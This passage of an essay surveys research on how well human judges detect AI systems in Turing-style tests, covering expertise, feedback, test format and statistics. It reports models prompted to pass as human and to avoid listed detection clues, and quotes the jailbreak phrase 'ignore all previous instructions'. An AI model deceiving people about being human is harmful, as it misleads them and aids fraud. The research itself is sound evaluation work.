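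Psychiatrists failed at this, although climbers partly succeeded at something similar. One reason may be that psychiatrists are trained to tell paranoid patients from other people. PARRY was built to show the signs of paranoia, so by those criteria it counted as a patient. The psychiatrists had no particular practice in telling real paranoid patients from artificial ones, because their work would never have required it. The computer scientists knew about programs, but presumably had little idea how a paranoid patient talks.

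The patient's role also made PARRY's faults harder to spot. A judge will normally become suspicious if a program dodges a question or takes offence for no reason, but in an interview with a paranoid patient the same reply looks like a symptom. The judges also had only transcripts, so a psychiatrist who noticed something odd couldn't ask follow-up questions, as the climbers could. Because both the format and the subject made judging harder, PARRY's success is weak evidence that psychiatrists are poor judges in general. It does show that people from a relevant-sounding profession won't necessarily judge well, so the evaluator has to ask whether their knowledge covers the particular difference the test is about.

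### Judges who know the person

As argued in the last section, strangers are nearly useless for judging whether a system can stand in for a particular person. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared strangers and acquaintances on the same task.

A volunteer gave the researchers more than 72,000 private messages spanning about ten years. The researchers used them to make a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, imitate the volunteer in five ways. The first was fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the messages. The second and third left the model unchanged and looked up relevant old messages for each reply, one by ordinary search (retrieval) and the other through a more elaborate memory system. The last two combined fine-tuning with each kind of look-up. For each of 60 prompts, half everyday chat and half about personal opinions, the judges saw the volunteer's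 real reply and five imitations in shuffled order. They ranked the six replies by how likely they were to come from the volunteer.

Seven of the judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years. The other five were strangers, who read a short profile of the volunteer's education, work experience and demographic details. The researchers left out close relatives.

The acquaintances ranked the real reply first more often than any of the imitations. In pairwise comparisons, they also preferred it to the best imitation, which combined fine-tuning with memory (p = 0.006). The strangers, however, preferred the replies of the system that used memory without fine-tuning to the volunteer's real replies (p = 0.00000005).

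The strangers thought that one of the imitations sounded more like the volunteer than the volunteer did. The acquaintances ranked the imitations differently, and found the two systems that only looked up old messages least convincing. One of those two was the system the strangers had preferred, so a developer who tested only with strangers would have picked it.

One prompt asked whether the volunteer preferred the opportunities of big cities or the slower pace of small ones. The volunteer's real answer began "Big cities" and gave a short reason. The memory system without fine-tuning produced a reply that also leaned towards big cities, but mentioned sometimes wanting to slow down and enjoy the quiet of a small town. A stranger would have no grounds for objecting to that reply, yet it had the worst average rank of the six.

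However, the experiment had only one volunteer, and the tiny p-value for the strangers comes from many rankings by only five people. Those five strangers' preferences are unlikely to be due to luck, but five other strangers might have different tastes. The model was also small by current standards, so a stronger one might do better with the friends. The reversal between the two pools is the most interesting result, and somebody should repeat the experiment with more targets and far more judges.

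Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, used a live conversation instead. In their Personal Imitation Game, the judge chats for up to ten minutes in one chat room with two players, a target the judge knows and an impersonator. The judge has to say which is the target.

They first ran the game with people only, in ten groups of three who knew each other well. Each group played three rounds, and judges picked the right person in 17 of 30 (57%), which is not significantly different from chance (p = 0.58). This is surprisingly poor for people trying to recognise a friend. It is also a useful baseline, because a machine that fooled friends half the time would be doing about as well as another friend.

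The researchers then built a system to imitate the paper's lead author, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, an archive of about 434,000 messages, a personality test and an autobiography. The judges came from a group of 20 of his friends and colleagues, who had known him for two to thirteen years. Nobody told them beforehand that a machine was involved.

| Who played | Judge's choice | 95% confidence interval |
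|---|---|---|
| Target against a human friend (baseline) | Target in 17 of 30 rounds | 39% to 73% |
| AI system against a human friend, both posing as the author | AI system in 7 of 10 rounds | 40% to 89% |
| Author against AI system | Author in 13 of 20 rounds | 43% to 82% |

Taken at face value, the results suggest that the system imitated the author better than his friends could but was less convincing than the author himself. Wellyanto and colleagues rightly offer this only as a hypothesis, since none of the rates differs significantly from 50%. In 20 rounds, judges would have had to pick the author at least 15 times to beat chance by the usual standard. If the true rate were 65%, an experiment would need about 85 rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The experiment again had only one target, and he had to keep up two chats at once in the rounds where he played against the system.

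Wellyanto and colleagues write that "the most discerning judges are the ones closest to the person". The strangers in Guo and colleagues' test make this plausible, but the Personal Imitation Game offers little support for it. In the human rounds, the group with the closest relationships got every answer wrong, while the two next-closest groups got every answer right. The impersonators in those groups were also close friends of the target, so they could use what they knew to imitate the target just as well as the judges could use it to detect the imitation. A machine given ten years of someone's messages has a similar advantage.

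Friends noticed things a stranger would have missed. One complained that the system used the phrase "let's gooooo" too early, when the author usually saved it for the end of a conversation. Another correctly picked the author because he mentioned New Orleans, where the two had been for a bachelor party. But that judge was lucky the subject came up, because the organizers gave the players a topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and warned that unrelated personal questions could cost them the prize. They wanted to rule out questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?", which would make the game trivial.

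The rule makes sense for studying whether people can recognise a friend's manner, but it removes much of the reason for choosing friends as judges. It may also help explain why they did so poorly even against human impersonators. Someone who gets a strange message from a brother asking for money can ask about a shared memory, such as a birthday present. An evaluator who wants to know whether a system could deceive a person's family should let the judges ask such questions.

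## What makes a judge hard to fool

A judge who went to the same university as the human witness, or has known them for years, can recognise them more easily. Most tests pair strangers, though, so those judges have to be good at recognising the machine. People often say these judges need "expertise", a word that covers at least four different things.

General familiarity with chatbots comes from using them, say for recipes or help with a spreadsheet. Technical knowledge means understanding how language models work, as the engineers who train them do. Practice at detection comes from judging many texts or conversations, ideally learning the answer each time. Questioning skill is the ability to think of messages that a person and a machine will answer differently. A judge can have one of these without the others. A teacher who spots AI-written essays at a glance may run out of questions after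 two minutes of live chat.

Familiarity and technical knowledge are the easiest things to ask judges about in a questionnaire, but neither has reliably predicted accuracy.

### What the questionnaires found

Jones and Bergen asked participants in each of their experiments how much they knew about language models and how often they used chatbots. The 2023 experiment ran on a public website, and the 2024 experiment was the two-party test with Prolific workers. For the three-party test, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), they analysed students and Prolific workers separately.

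| Experiment | Self-rated knowledge of language models | Frequency of chatbot use | Number of games played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public website, 2023 | More knowledge, more accurate (p = 0.012) | No significant effect | More games, more accurate (p < 0.001) |
| Two-party, 2024 | No significant effect (p = 0.87) | No significant effect | One game each |
| Three-party, students | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |
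| Three-party, Prolific workers | No significant effect | No significant effect | More games, more accurate (p = 0.03) |

The 2023 result for knowledge is weaker than it looks. Most of the effect came from a gap between people who said they knew nothing about language models and everyone else, so knowing a lot was hardly better than knowing a little. Jones and Bergen also tested at least four other characteristics, and a standard correction for multiple tests would have lowered the threshold for significance to 0.01, which the result just misses. Before running the 2024 experiment, they predicted that knowledgeable interrogators would do better, but those interrogators did not.

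In the three-party test, a few of the judges' traits correlated with their accuracy. Students who thought they had judged well tended to be right (p = 0.03), but Prolific workers' opinions of their own performance did not predict their accuracy. Among the Prolific workers, but not the students, men were more accurate than women, and so were people who rated AI as less intelligent. With about nine variables and two pools, chance alone would produce roughly one such correlation. Jones and Bergen also report that people who did research with language models were no more accurate than the rest, though presumably few of the undergraduates and online workers did such research.

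Other researchers have found similar results with people who read texts rather than chat. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) found that frequent chatbot users did better in only one of four conditions. *Detecting AI-Generated Text*, a 2024 review, mentions six students who averaged only 59% despite already being familiar with AI-written text.

Knowledge may still help judges, because these results rely on self-ratings, which measure it poorly. Someone who has watched a few videos about ChatGPT may tick "very knowledgeable", while a programmer who knows how much there is to learn ticks "somewhat". Random errors like these hide any real link between knowledge and accuracy. The question may also be about the wrong kind of knowledge, since a person can understand how a model predicts the next word without knowing which words it overuses.

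Frequency of use has a different problem, because it groups together people who use chatbots in very different ways. Someone who has a chatbot fix code every day may read almost none of its prose, while someone who edits its drafts every day reads a lot of it. An evaluator who asks only how often they use chatbots will count the two as equally experienced. The evaluator would learn more from a short test on known cases than from either question.

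### Readers who write with AI

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) looked at what people use language models for. They hired freelancers to read non-fiction articles in English, half from American newspapers and magazines and half written by AI models. The readers labelled each article as human or AI, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their decision. Nobody trained them or told them which answers were wrong.

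Of the first five readers, four either didn't use language models or used them only for things other than writing. They did little better than chance, flagging 57% of the AI articles but also 52% of the human ones. The fifth edited AI-generated text every day and was almost perfect. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with similar experience, and all four did about as well on the same 60 articles. On average, these five experts caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones.

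The result is convincing because the researchers recruited the last four by background, and those people turned out to be good at the task. If the researchers had simply called their best readers experts, it would have been no surprise that the experts did well. But nine readers is a tiny sample. The experts also used models for editing, copywriting and creative writing, so they may owe some of their skill to working with words rather than to using AI.

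Confidence was a much weaker sign of skill than background. The four weak readers rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.39 for the experts. An evaluator who recruited judges by confidence could easily have hired weak readers.

The five experts went on to read 300 articles in all, including some by OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-pro and others by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To make detection harder, the researchers paraphrased one batch. For another, they compiled a guidebook of the clues the experts said they looked for and told o1-pro to avoid them all.

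The experts' majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles, although individually they made between 12 and 64 errors, with an average of 28. If five readers each made 28 errors independently of one another, their majority vote would be wrong on about two articles, so the panel did roughly as well as independent readers would. The experts also looked for different things. One noticed that AI articles often included people called Emily or Sarah (63% of the GPT-4o articles had at least one), while another paid attention to whether the quotations sounded natural.

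The reader with 64 errors caught between 87% and 100% of the AI articles in the first three batches, but only 17% of those by o1-pro and none of those o1-pro wrote with the guidebook. The reader had begun to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used plenty of both. Another reader, who had never used Claude, relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses. In the Claude batch, that reader missed a fifth of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones as AI. Experience with one model may therefore be of limited help with the next, and all the models in this study date from 2024.

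It is hard to say how much of this would carry over to a live conversation. The experts had up to 1,000 words to read. They cited vocabulary most often, in 53% of their explanations, followed by sentence structure at 36%. But the games in the three-party test were short, and the persona prompt included an instruction to keep most replies under five words. Replies that short have no formulaic conclusion and hardly any vocabulary to judge. An interrogator can make up for this by asking questions, but Russell and colleagues' readers never had to come up with any.

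Their results show that some people can recognise AI-written articles that others can't, but the same people might not catch a persona-prompted model in five minutes of chat. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology to find out whether anyone can do that reliably. Evaluators who try this should also invite some editors.

### Practice and feedback

In the 2023 experiment, interrogators became more accurate with both human and machine witnesses as they played more games. Growing suspicion alone is an unlikely explanation, because it would have made them worse at recognising humans. When few people were online, the website kept pairing players with machines, and some players said they had come to expect one. Jones and Bergen removed 2,104 games for this reason.

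Good players may also have stayed longer, which is harder to rule out. Almost half of the participants left after one game, and people who enjoy catching chatbots are probably better at it than people who get bored. To separate the effect of learning from the effect of who stays, researchers have to choose at random who gets the chance to learn.

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested 254 native speakers of Czech. Each participant read 17 pairs of passages, each about 100 words long, and had to pick the human-written passage in each pair. Both passages continued the same text, but one came from the original author and the other from GPT-4o. A random half of the participants saw the correct answer after every pair, and the others learned their results only at the end.

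The group with feedback got 65.1% right, against 55.4% for the group without it. With feedback, each additional pair raised the odds of a correct answer by about 5%. The other group did not improve over 17 pairs, so practice alone evidently did not help.

Practice had no clear effect in the three-party test, perhaps because interrogators played at most four games and learned how they had done only after the last one.

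Feedback also affected how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. The two groups were about equally confident on average, but when people without feedback gave the highest confidence rating, they were right less than half the time. Some were repeatedly wrong, probably because nobody told them they were following a bad rule. One such rule seems to have been that the easier passage to read must be the human one. Without feedback, people were far more likely to be right when the human passage was easier to read, and feedback weakened this pattern considerably.

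The other characteristics Milička and colleagues measured provide little further evidence that familiarity with AI or technical knowledge helps judges. How often participants used AI made no significant difference in either group. Participants with a background in computer science did better than those from the humanities or natural sciences, but only in the group with feedback, and the whole experiment included only 11 people with that background.

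Showing judges examples may work better than telling them what to look for. Milička and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that tested three kinds of brief training before a detection task: written advice about useful and misleading clues, labelled examples with explanations, and pairs of texts to compare. Only the labelled examples produced a significant improvement. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* reports a similarly modest gain, from 61% to 67%, for teachers of English as a second language after a little exposure to AI-written essays and some self-training.

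A gain of six or ten points is useful, but judges with 65% or 67% accuracy still get about a third of cases wrong. These were also reading tasks, so nobody learned to ask better questions. A training programme for interrogators would have to give feedback on their questions as well as their verdicts.

### What interrogators ask

In the three-party test, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, about things like the witness's job or what they had done that day. They asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of the games, and about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

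The most accurate interrogators said something bizarre to see how the witness would react, or tried to override the model's instructions with a command such as "ignore all previous instructions", which is known as a jailbreak. A jailbreak can work because a model receives both its persona and the interrogator's messages as text, and may follow the interrogator's command instead of keeping to its persona. A human witness has no hidden instructions and will probably just be confused. Small talk is much easier for a model, because it can invent a job or a hobby that the interrogator can't check.

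Nobody assigned these strategies at random, so telling all judges to use jailbreaks may not make them more accurate. In the 2024 experiment, interrogators who accused the witness of being an AI were right 80% of the time, but Jones and Bergen point out that the accusation may have followed a correct suspicion. Similarly, interrogators who have already noticed something odd may be more likely to try a jailbreak, and people who know about jailbreaks may be better judges anyway.

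Nor have the same strategies worked every time:

- In 2023, speaking a language other than English was among the most successful. The persona prompt for the later three-party test told the models that they spoke only American English.
- Questions about logic and maths went with 78% accuracy in 2024, and questions about human experiences with 75%.
- In the three-party test, questions about human experiences were among the least effective, along with questions about the weather.

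The models and the format both changed between these experiments, so it isn't clear why human experiences stopped being a good topic. Either way, evaluators shouldn't rely on a list of questions that worked on earlier models.

Interrogators' reasons for their verdicts followed a similar pattern to their questions. The most common reasons concerned linguistic style, such as a typo or a "humanly" turn of phrase. Interrogators tended to be most accurate when they cited how a witness handled questions, or something the witness didn't know. One correctly chose a witness as the human for not knowing "something that any AI should know". Style was easier to fake, since the persona prompt told the models to leave out apostrophes and never to end a sentence with a full stop. A judge who took sloppy punctuation as a sign of humanity could therefore be fooled by a model following the prompt.

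### Slang in the Finnish test

When Segersven and Henttonen ran their Finnish test in May 2026, they expected Finnish judges to catch the model, partly because everyday spoken Finnish differs so much from the written standard. A model that had learned mostly from written Finnish might sound stiff.

Thirty-six people recruited through Tampere University completed the test. Each judged one game while answering another player's questions. The judge typed a question and saw two replies together, one from a human and one from ChatGPT 5.2. The judge then chose the reply they thought was human, rated their confidence and explained the choice. After at least three questions, the judge gave a final verdict on the whole conversation. Games had no time limit and took 30 to 100 minutes.

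Segersven and Henttonen asked the model to write its own persona prompt. They added only an instruction to make each reply about as long as the human's, which removed a clue that might have helped the judges.

The final verdicts were 17 right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. Across all the games, the judges made 178 assessments of individual pairs of replies, of which 66 were right, 70 wrong and 42 undecided. That gives an identification ratio of (66 − 70) / 178, or about −0.02, where 0 is chance level.

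But the overall figure conceals large differences between the ways they made up their minds. The researchers sorted the 178 assessments by the main basis for each decision. The differences between right and wrong answers below follow from the published ratios:

| Basis of the decision | Assessments | Right minus wrong | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories, tastes and feelings | 73 | +10 | 0.14 |
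| Language, such as slang, grammar and typos | 58 | −20 | −0.35 |
| Known or presumed limits and habits of language models | 24 | +7 | 0.29 |
| Access to the physical world | 14 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier replies | 9 | −1 | −0.11 |

Judges who relied on language did significantly worse than judges who didn't (p < 0.001). Those who looked for the limits of language models had the best ratio, but with only 24 assessments the advantage fell just short of significance (p = 0.059). Looking for a personal self helped slightly (p = 0.043).

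One judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. The first witness said, in Segersven and Henttonen's English translation, not to stress so much about what others think, because things "aren't always gonna work out as planned". The second said to start exercising earlier and to buy Bitcoin on turning 18.

The judge chose the first witness as the human, citing a missing comma and the colloquial word *mee*, translated as "gonna". Segersven and Henttonen present this as an example of a misleading strategy, so the first witness was presumably the model. The second reply gave much more specific advice, but the judge cited only style.

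Judges often misread colloquial language. In all 23 assessments where they explicitly gave it as a reason, they took it as a sign of a human. Two of those assessments were right, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided, a ratio of (2 − 15) / 23, or about −0.57. The model had written its own prompt, which included instructions to use everyday expressions and incomplete sentences.

The judges had reason to use this rule. In earlier imitation games between people, language had consistently been the most accurate basis for a decision, because outsiders struggle to reproduce a group's way of talking. The Finns were good judges of Finnish but had an outdated idea of what a machine could write, even though 55 of the 66 people who registered for the test said they used language models. Russell and colleagues' reader made the same mistake with o1-pro's slang, despite having far more experience with AI-written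 text than most people.

The judges would still not have been good at the task if they had stopped going by language. Without the 58 decisions based on language, they had 16 more right answers than wrong ones in 120 assessments, a ratio of only 0.13. Looking for a personal self worked better than going by language, but judges who had done so at least once were less confident in their final verdicts.

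The categories are somewhat uncertain too. Segersven and Henttonen coded all 178 assessments separately, disagreed on 69, and settled those by discussion. They also relied mainly on the judges' own explanations, and people don't always know why they made a choice.

Jones and Bergen suggest teaching interrogators the strategies that seem to work. A useful trial would randomly assign judges to use small talk, strange remarks, jailbreaks or questions about a model's known weaknesses. After every game, a random half of each group would learn whether they had judged correctly. If the jailbreak group did no better than the small-talk group, jailbreaks probably succeeded in earlier tests because of the kind of people who thought of using them.

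## Setting the conditions of judging

Test designers can get better verdicts from a panel by training the judges or by changing the test. The same person may judge well with plenty of time and a human witness for comparison, but badly with only two minutes and one witness.

### One witness or two

In 2024 Jones and Bergen gave each judge a single witness. This two-party format is easier to run, and the machine's score doesn't depend on which human it is paired with. In a three-party test, a machine can win because the human witness is dull or evasive.

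For their 2026 paper, Jones and Bergen switched to a three-party test. They expected this to be harder for the machine because the judge can compare it with a real person and can't call everyone human or everyone a machine.

The 2024 result is now mainly of historical interest. Jones and Bergen presented GPT-4's 54% pass rate as the first robust evidence that any system could pass an interactive two-party test. With only 100 games, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 44% to 63%. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, reached 50% with the same persona prompt. Jones and Bergen had predicted that GPT-4 would do better, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.62). If judges respond similarly to two such different models, the prompt probably has a large effect on their verdicts.

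A human witness alongside GPT-4 might have helped those judges only a little. Suppose a judge makes up their mind about each witness separately, and tosses a coin if both seem human or both seem like machines. At the 2024 rates (67% for humans, 54% for GPT-4):

- The judge gets both right in 0.67 × 0.46 ≈ 31% of games.
- The judge gets both wrong in 0.33 × 0.54 ≈ 18% of games.
- The judge tosses a coin in the other 51%, and wins half the tosses.

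That comes to about 56.5% accuracy, the same as the judge would score on single witnesses if half were human and half were machines. The second witness helps only if the judge can beat chance in the tied cases by asking which of the two seems more human. Under the usual statistical model of such choices, accuracy would rise to about 59%. The three-party test therefore helps mainly by preventing a judge's general leaning towards "human" or "machine" from affecting the score.

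The second witness also has a drawback, because the judge has to run two conversations in the same five minutes. Prolific workers took ELIZA for a human in 22% of the two-party games and 27% of the three-party ones. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the comparison helped.

### Five minutes or fifteen

Five-minute conversations are a convention, but some tests have been much shorter. Wellyanto and colleagues describe a two-party online game with two-minute chats and more than 1.5 million players, who were right in 68% of games overall and 60% of games against a bot. Jones and Bergen's judges had more than twice as long in 2024 but correctly identified GPT-4 as an AI only 46% of the time. The models and prompts also differed, so comparing the studies reveals little about the effect of time and doesn't show that extra time hurts.

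Comparing long and short games within one study can also mislead. In the five-minute three-party games, Jones and Bergen found that interrogators were more accurate in longer games against LLaMA (p = 0.013) but less accurate in longer games against ELIZA (p = 0.038). Interrogators could give their verdict early, and those who recognised ELIZA at once had no reason to go on. The longer ELIZA games were therefore probably the ones where the interrogator was struggling, and ELIZA is unlikely to have become more convincing as it talked.

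To test the effect of time properly, Jones and Bergen ran a 15-minute version in which nobody could stop early. They recruited 205 new Prolific workers, who played 396 games, and the median conversation grew from 8 messages to 22. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so GPT-5 took its place, with the same persona prompt. The machines' wins can be set beside those from the earlier Prolific games:

| Machine witness | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
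|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, then GPT-5, with persona | 111 of 147 (76%) | 89 of 150 (59%) |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B with persona | 90 of 139 (65%) | 84 of 151 (56%) |
| ELIZA | 20 of 73 (27%) | 16 of 95 (17%) |

GPT-5's 59% was only just significantly above chance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.05), but the judges clearly weren't identifying it as an AI. Jones and Bergen reasonably conclude that time pressure did not cause the earlier results, since judges with three times as long still couldn't pick out either language model.

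However, the machines did worse in every row. The first row compares two different models, so it is weak evidence about the effect of time. LLaMA and ELIZA were unchanged, and each lost about ten points. Neither drop is significant on its own (p ≈ 0.1 for both), and the new judges may have had more experience with chatbots by then. Even so, tripling the time probably helps judges a bit, though not those who are looking for the wrong things. The Finnish judges in Segersven and Henttonen's study took between 30 and 100 minutes over a game and still did no better than chance.

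Jones and Bergen suggest tests lasting one or several hours, which would better show whether a model could sustain a long scam. A fraudster who courts a victim for weeks has to stay consistent over hundreds of messages, and a 15-minute chat hardly tests that.

### Questioning or reading

Unlike people who only read transcripts, interrogators can choose their own questions and follow up on suspicious answers. They also see how long each reply takes, and taking part may keep them more alert. These advantages could make them much more accurate.

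The first direct comparison seemed to confirm this. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans in displaced and inverted Turing tests*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) showed 500 transcripts from the 2023 public website experiment to 109 students, who read 50 each. The original interrogators had been right in 64.8% of these games, while the students were right 48.6% of the time.

But the interrogators had come to the website through social media, while the readers were psychology students earning course credit. Rathi and colleagues warned that they couldn't separate the effect of reading from the effect of using different people.

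Rathi, Bergen and Jones repeated the comparison in 2025 in *Judging the Judges*, with interrogators and readers from the same student population. They alternated the two halves of the experiment so that neither group judged much later than the other. The 111 undergraduate interrogators played 616 two-party games, some against humans and the rest against ELIZA or GPT-4o with one of nine prompts. Another 50 students each read 50 of the transcripts.

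| Judges | Right about humans | Right about machines | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrogators | 71% | 60% | 64% |
| Readers | 73% | 53% | 60% |

The gap had shrunk to four points and was not significant (p = 0.39). The overall figures also need some care because 395 of the 616 games had a machine witness, so a judge who always answered "machine" would have scored 64%, the same as the interrogators. If half the witnesses had been human, the rates in the table would give 65.5% for interrogators and 63% for readers, a gap of 2.5 points.

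The earlier 16 points therefore probably came mostly from drawing readers and interrogators from different pools. The readers were students in both studies. They reached the same verdict as the interrogator 55% of the time when the interrogators were strangers from the internet, and 68% of the time when they were fellow students. Rathi and colleagues suggest that similar people have similar ideas of how humans and machines behave, so when a fellow student asks the questions, a student reader gets roughly the evidence they would have asked for themselves. This isn't proven, since the machine witnesses also changed between the two studies.

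Rathi and colleagues suggest that the gap may be small because the interrogators didn't know what to ask, or because GPT-4o was good enough to pass as human whatever they asked. If the first explanation is right, a skilled interrogator could still gain a lot from being in the conversation. Most interrogators in these tests make small talk, and readers lose little by not being able to do the same.

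With ordinary judges, then, reading transcripts is a reasonable substitute for questioning. It is much cheaper and doesn't require two people to be online at the same time. An evaluator could also have a few skilled interrogators produce the transcripts and a large panel judge them, though nobody in these studies tried that.

### What judges are told, paid and allowed to ask

Participants in the 2024 test read that they would meet either a human or an AI and that the interrogator had to work out which. This put them on their guard, so Jones and Bergen think their figures are a lower bound on how often such a system would deceive unsuspecting people in everyday life. Evaluators who want to measure that kind of deception have to leave out the warning and explain the purpose afterwards. If they want to know whether people can tell the difference when they try, they should give the warning and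 preferably the odds of meeting a machine.

Much less is known about pay. The 2024 task paid $2.50 for an expected ten minutes of work, while Jones and Bergen gave course credit to the students in their three-party test. They suggest offering incentives in future tests to find out whether higher stakes make judges more discerning. A bonus for correct verdicts would presumably make lazy judges try harder. It would help less if a judge wrongly believed, for example, that slang is a sign of a human, because the judge might just look for slang more carefully.

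Flat pay also gives judges a reason to finish early, because a quick guess earns as much as a careful verdict. The median five-minute game lasted 4.2 minutes, so most judges evidently didn't rush, but an evaluator can remove this incentive by fixing the length of the game, as in the 15-minute version.

The software restricts what judges can ask, though people often don't think of its limits as rules. In the 2024 test, Jones and Bergen limited messages to 300 characters, let each player send only one at a time and blocked pasting. A judge couldn't paste in a long passage and ask for an instant summary, a request that might expose a machine because it answered too well. Human witnesses also couldn't send three short messages in a row, as people often do in real chats.

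They also disguised the machine's speed. The software held back each reply by one second, plus about 0.3 seconds for each character in it, 0.03 seconds for each character in the question and a random "thinking" time. A 30-character reply to a 40-character question therefore took at least:

1 + (0.3 × 30) + (0.03 × 40) ≈ 11 seconds

An animation showed the witness typing after a few seconds, whether or not anyone was typing. Games with a machine started after a wait about as long as the wait for a human partner.

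Judges paid attention to these delays. The judge who took GPT-4 for a human because of its slow answer about Addis Ababa was reacting to a pause that the software had added. Another, who was certain that a real person was an AI, complained of a "Long time for responses". Disguising the speed is justified if the test is about conversation, and a fraudster could add the same delays. But it removes a clue that judges would have with an undisguised chatbot, so the test would be easier for them without the delays.

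### The human witnesses

The confederate effect occurs when a judge mistakes a person for a machine, the reverse of the error evaluators usually worry about. The name comes from the Loebner Prize contests, where the hidden humans were called confederates. The 2003 contest had two confederates, a man and a woman. Two judges rated the man "definitely a machine" and two gave the woman the same rating, including one judge who gave it to both.

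The effect is also common among ordinary judges, who took a third of the human witnesses for machines in the 2024 test. Their usual reasons were that the witness seemed to be forcing a persona, was too informal or lacked personality, and they gave the same reasons when they correctly identified GPT-4. Jones and Bergen found that more confident judges were more often right about ELIZA but less often right about human witnesses. Rathi and colleagues print a conversation in which a student was 100% sure that a real person was an AI, and asked, "Who brings chips and guac to friendsgiving".

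In a three-party test, a judge who mistakes the machine for the human also mistakes a real person for a machine, which is known as the confederate effect. The machine's win rate therefore doesn't show whether the machine was impressive or the person was unconvincing. An evaluator could find out by having judges rate each witness separately before choosing between them.

The human witness's effort matters for the same reason. Suppose judges pick the human in 60% of games when the human takes part properly, but in only 40% when the human gives bored one-word answers. If a third of the human witnesses are bored, accuracy falls to about 53%, and the machine's win rate rises from 40% to about 47% even though the machine hasn't improved.

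Human witnesses also get much less help than the machine. In the 2024 test, GPT-4's prompt contained a few hundred words of advice on how to seem human, while the human witnesses were told only to convince the interrogator that they were human. Jones and Bergen wonder whether the humans in the later test would have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. That experiment would be easy to run and would show how much of the machine's advantage comes from coaching.

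Sharing a background with the judge should help the human witness, and the evidence mostly supports this. In the three-party test, students, who judged fellow students, did better than Prolific workers against all six machines, by 6 to 21 points. They did so even though the prompt gave the models some of the same common knowledge, such as the psychology courses offered that term.

But questions about campus life can't fully explain the students' advantage. Jones and Bergen compared the two pools' accuracy for each kind of question, and the students were ahead on all but one. If their advantage came from questions that only a student could answer, it should have been concentrated in those questions. Perhaps they recognised the way other students write, whatever the topic. Shared background still wasn't enough against GPT-4.5 with its persona, which the students picked as the human over a fellow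 student 69% of the time.

### A test that the machine failed

Temtsin and colleagues, whose judges came from the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, got the opposite result to Jones and Bergen's. Only one of their 37 interrogators mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human, whereas 21 of 37 chose wrongly when a man imitated a woman. The machine failed badly by Turing's own rule, which compares those two numbers.

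Temtsin and colleagues argue that none of the studies reporting a pass had faithfully applied Turing's instructions. The obvious inference is that a properly strict test catches the machine. But their test differed from the three-party test in San Diego in several ways at once:

| | Temtsin and colleagues | Jones and Bergen |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4.5, among others |
| Prompt | Answer formally, in at most two sentences | Play a young, introverted person who uses slang |
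| Time | No limit | 5 minutes, later 15 |
| Judges | No background in computer science or philosophy | Students and Prolific workers |

The prompt probably accounts for most of the gap. Among the San Diego students, GPT-4.5's win rate fell from 69% with the persona to 28% with the plain prompt. *Judging the Judges* found the same effect with an older model, GPT-4o. Readers took it for a human 84% of the time when its prompt asked for informal writing with spelling mistakes, and 30% of the time when the prompt only told it to seem human. An instruction to write formally would probably lower the rate further, because Rathi and colleagues found that judges gave excessive formality as one of their reasons for an AI verdict.

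The model seems to matter less. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o won 17% of its games against the students, 11 points fewer than GPT-4.5, and the samples are small enough that the difference could be chance. Jones and Bergen, however, stress the age of the models. They note that judges identified older models more than 90% of the time in two earlier three-party tests, including the Canterbury experiment.

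A model without a persona already loses 83% of its games when students have only five minutes to judge it. Canterbury's 97% is 14 points higher. A gap that large between samples of 54 and 37 games would arise by chance about one time in 25, so there may be a small real difference to explain. The formal style could easily account for it. Unlimited time may have contributed a few points, judging by the 15-minute games.

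The effects of the instructions and the judges' backgrounds are harder to determine, because nobody has varied them while holding the other conditions fixed. Barring computer scientists from judging should, if anything, have made the machine's task easier, but it may have made no difference, since technical knowledge has been a poor predictor of accuracy elsewhere.

The Canterbury result is therefore weak evidence that judges would detect a model with a persona prompt if Turing's rules were strictly applied. Researchers could settle the question by repeating the Canterbury test with a current model, giving half the judges the formal version and half the version with a persona.

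## Telling weak judges from a machine that matches humans

When judges can't pick out a machine, either it behaves just like a person or the judges have missed a difference. Segersven and Henttonen admit that they can't tell which explains their Finnish score, because skilful mimicry and poor judging would both produce it. An evaluator can better distinguish the two by measuring the judges' skill separately from their bias, testing them on a machine that is easier to detect, collecting enough verdicts, and checking whether anyone else can find a difference in the same text.

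### Sensitivity and leaning

In a two-party test, the hit rate is the share of humans that judges call human, and the false-alarm rate is the share of machines that they call human. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, turns these two rates into a measure of sensitivity (d') and a measure of leaning (c):

d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

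The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

The theory assumes that each witness seems more or less human to the judge, who says "human" whenever that impression passes some threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the average impressions that humans and machines make, so it is zero if the judge can't tell them apart. The judge's leaning, c, depends on the threshold, and is negative for a judge who says "human" readily and positive for a suspicious one.

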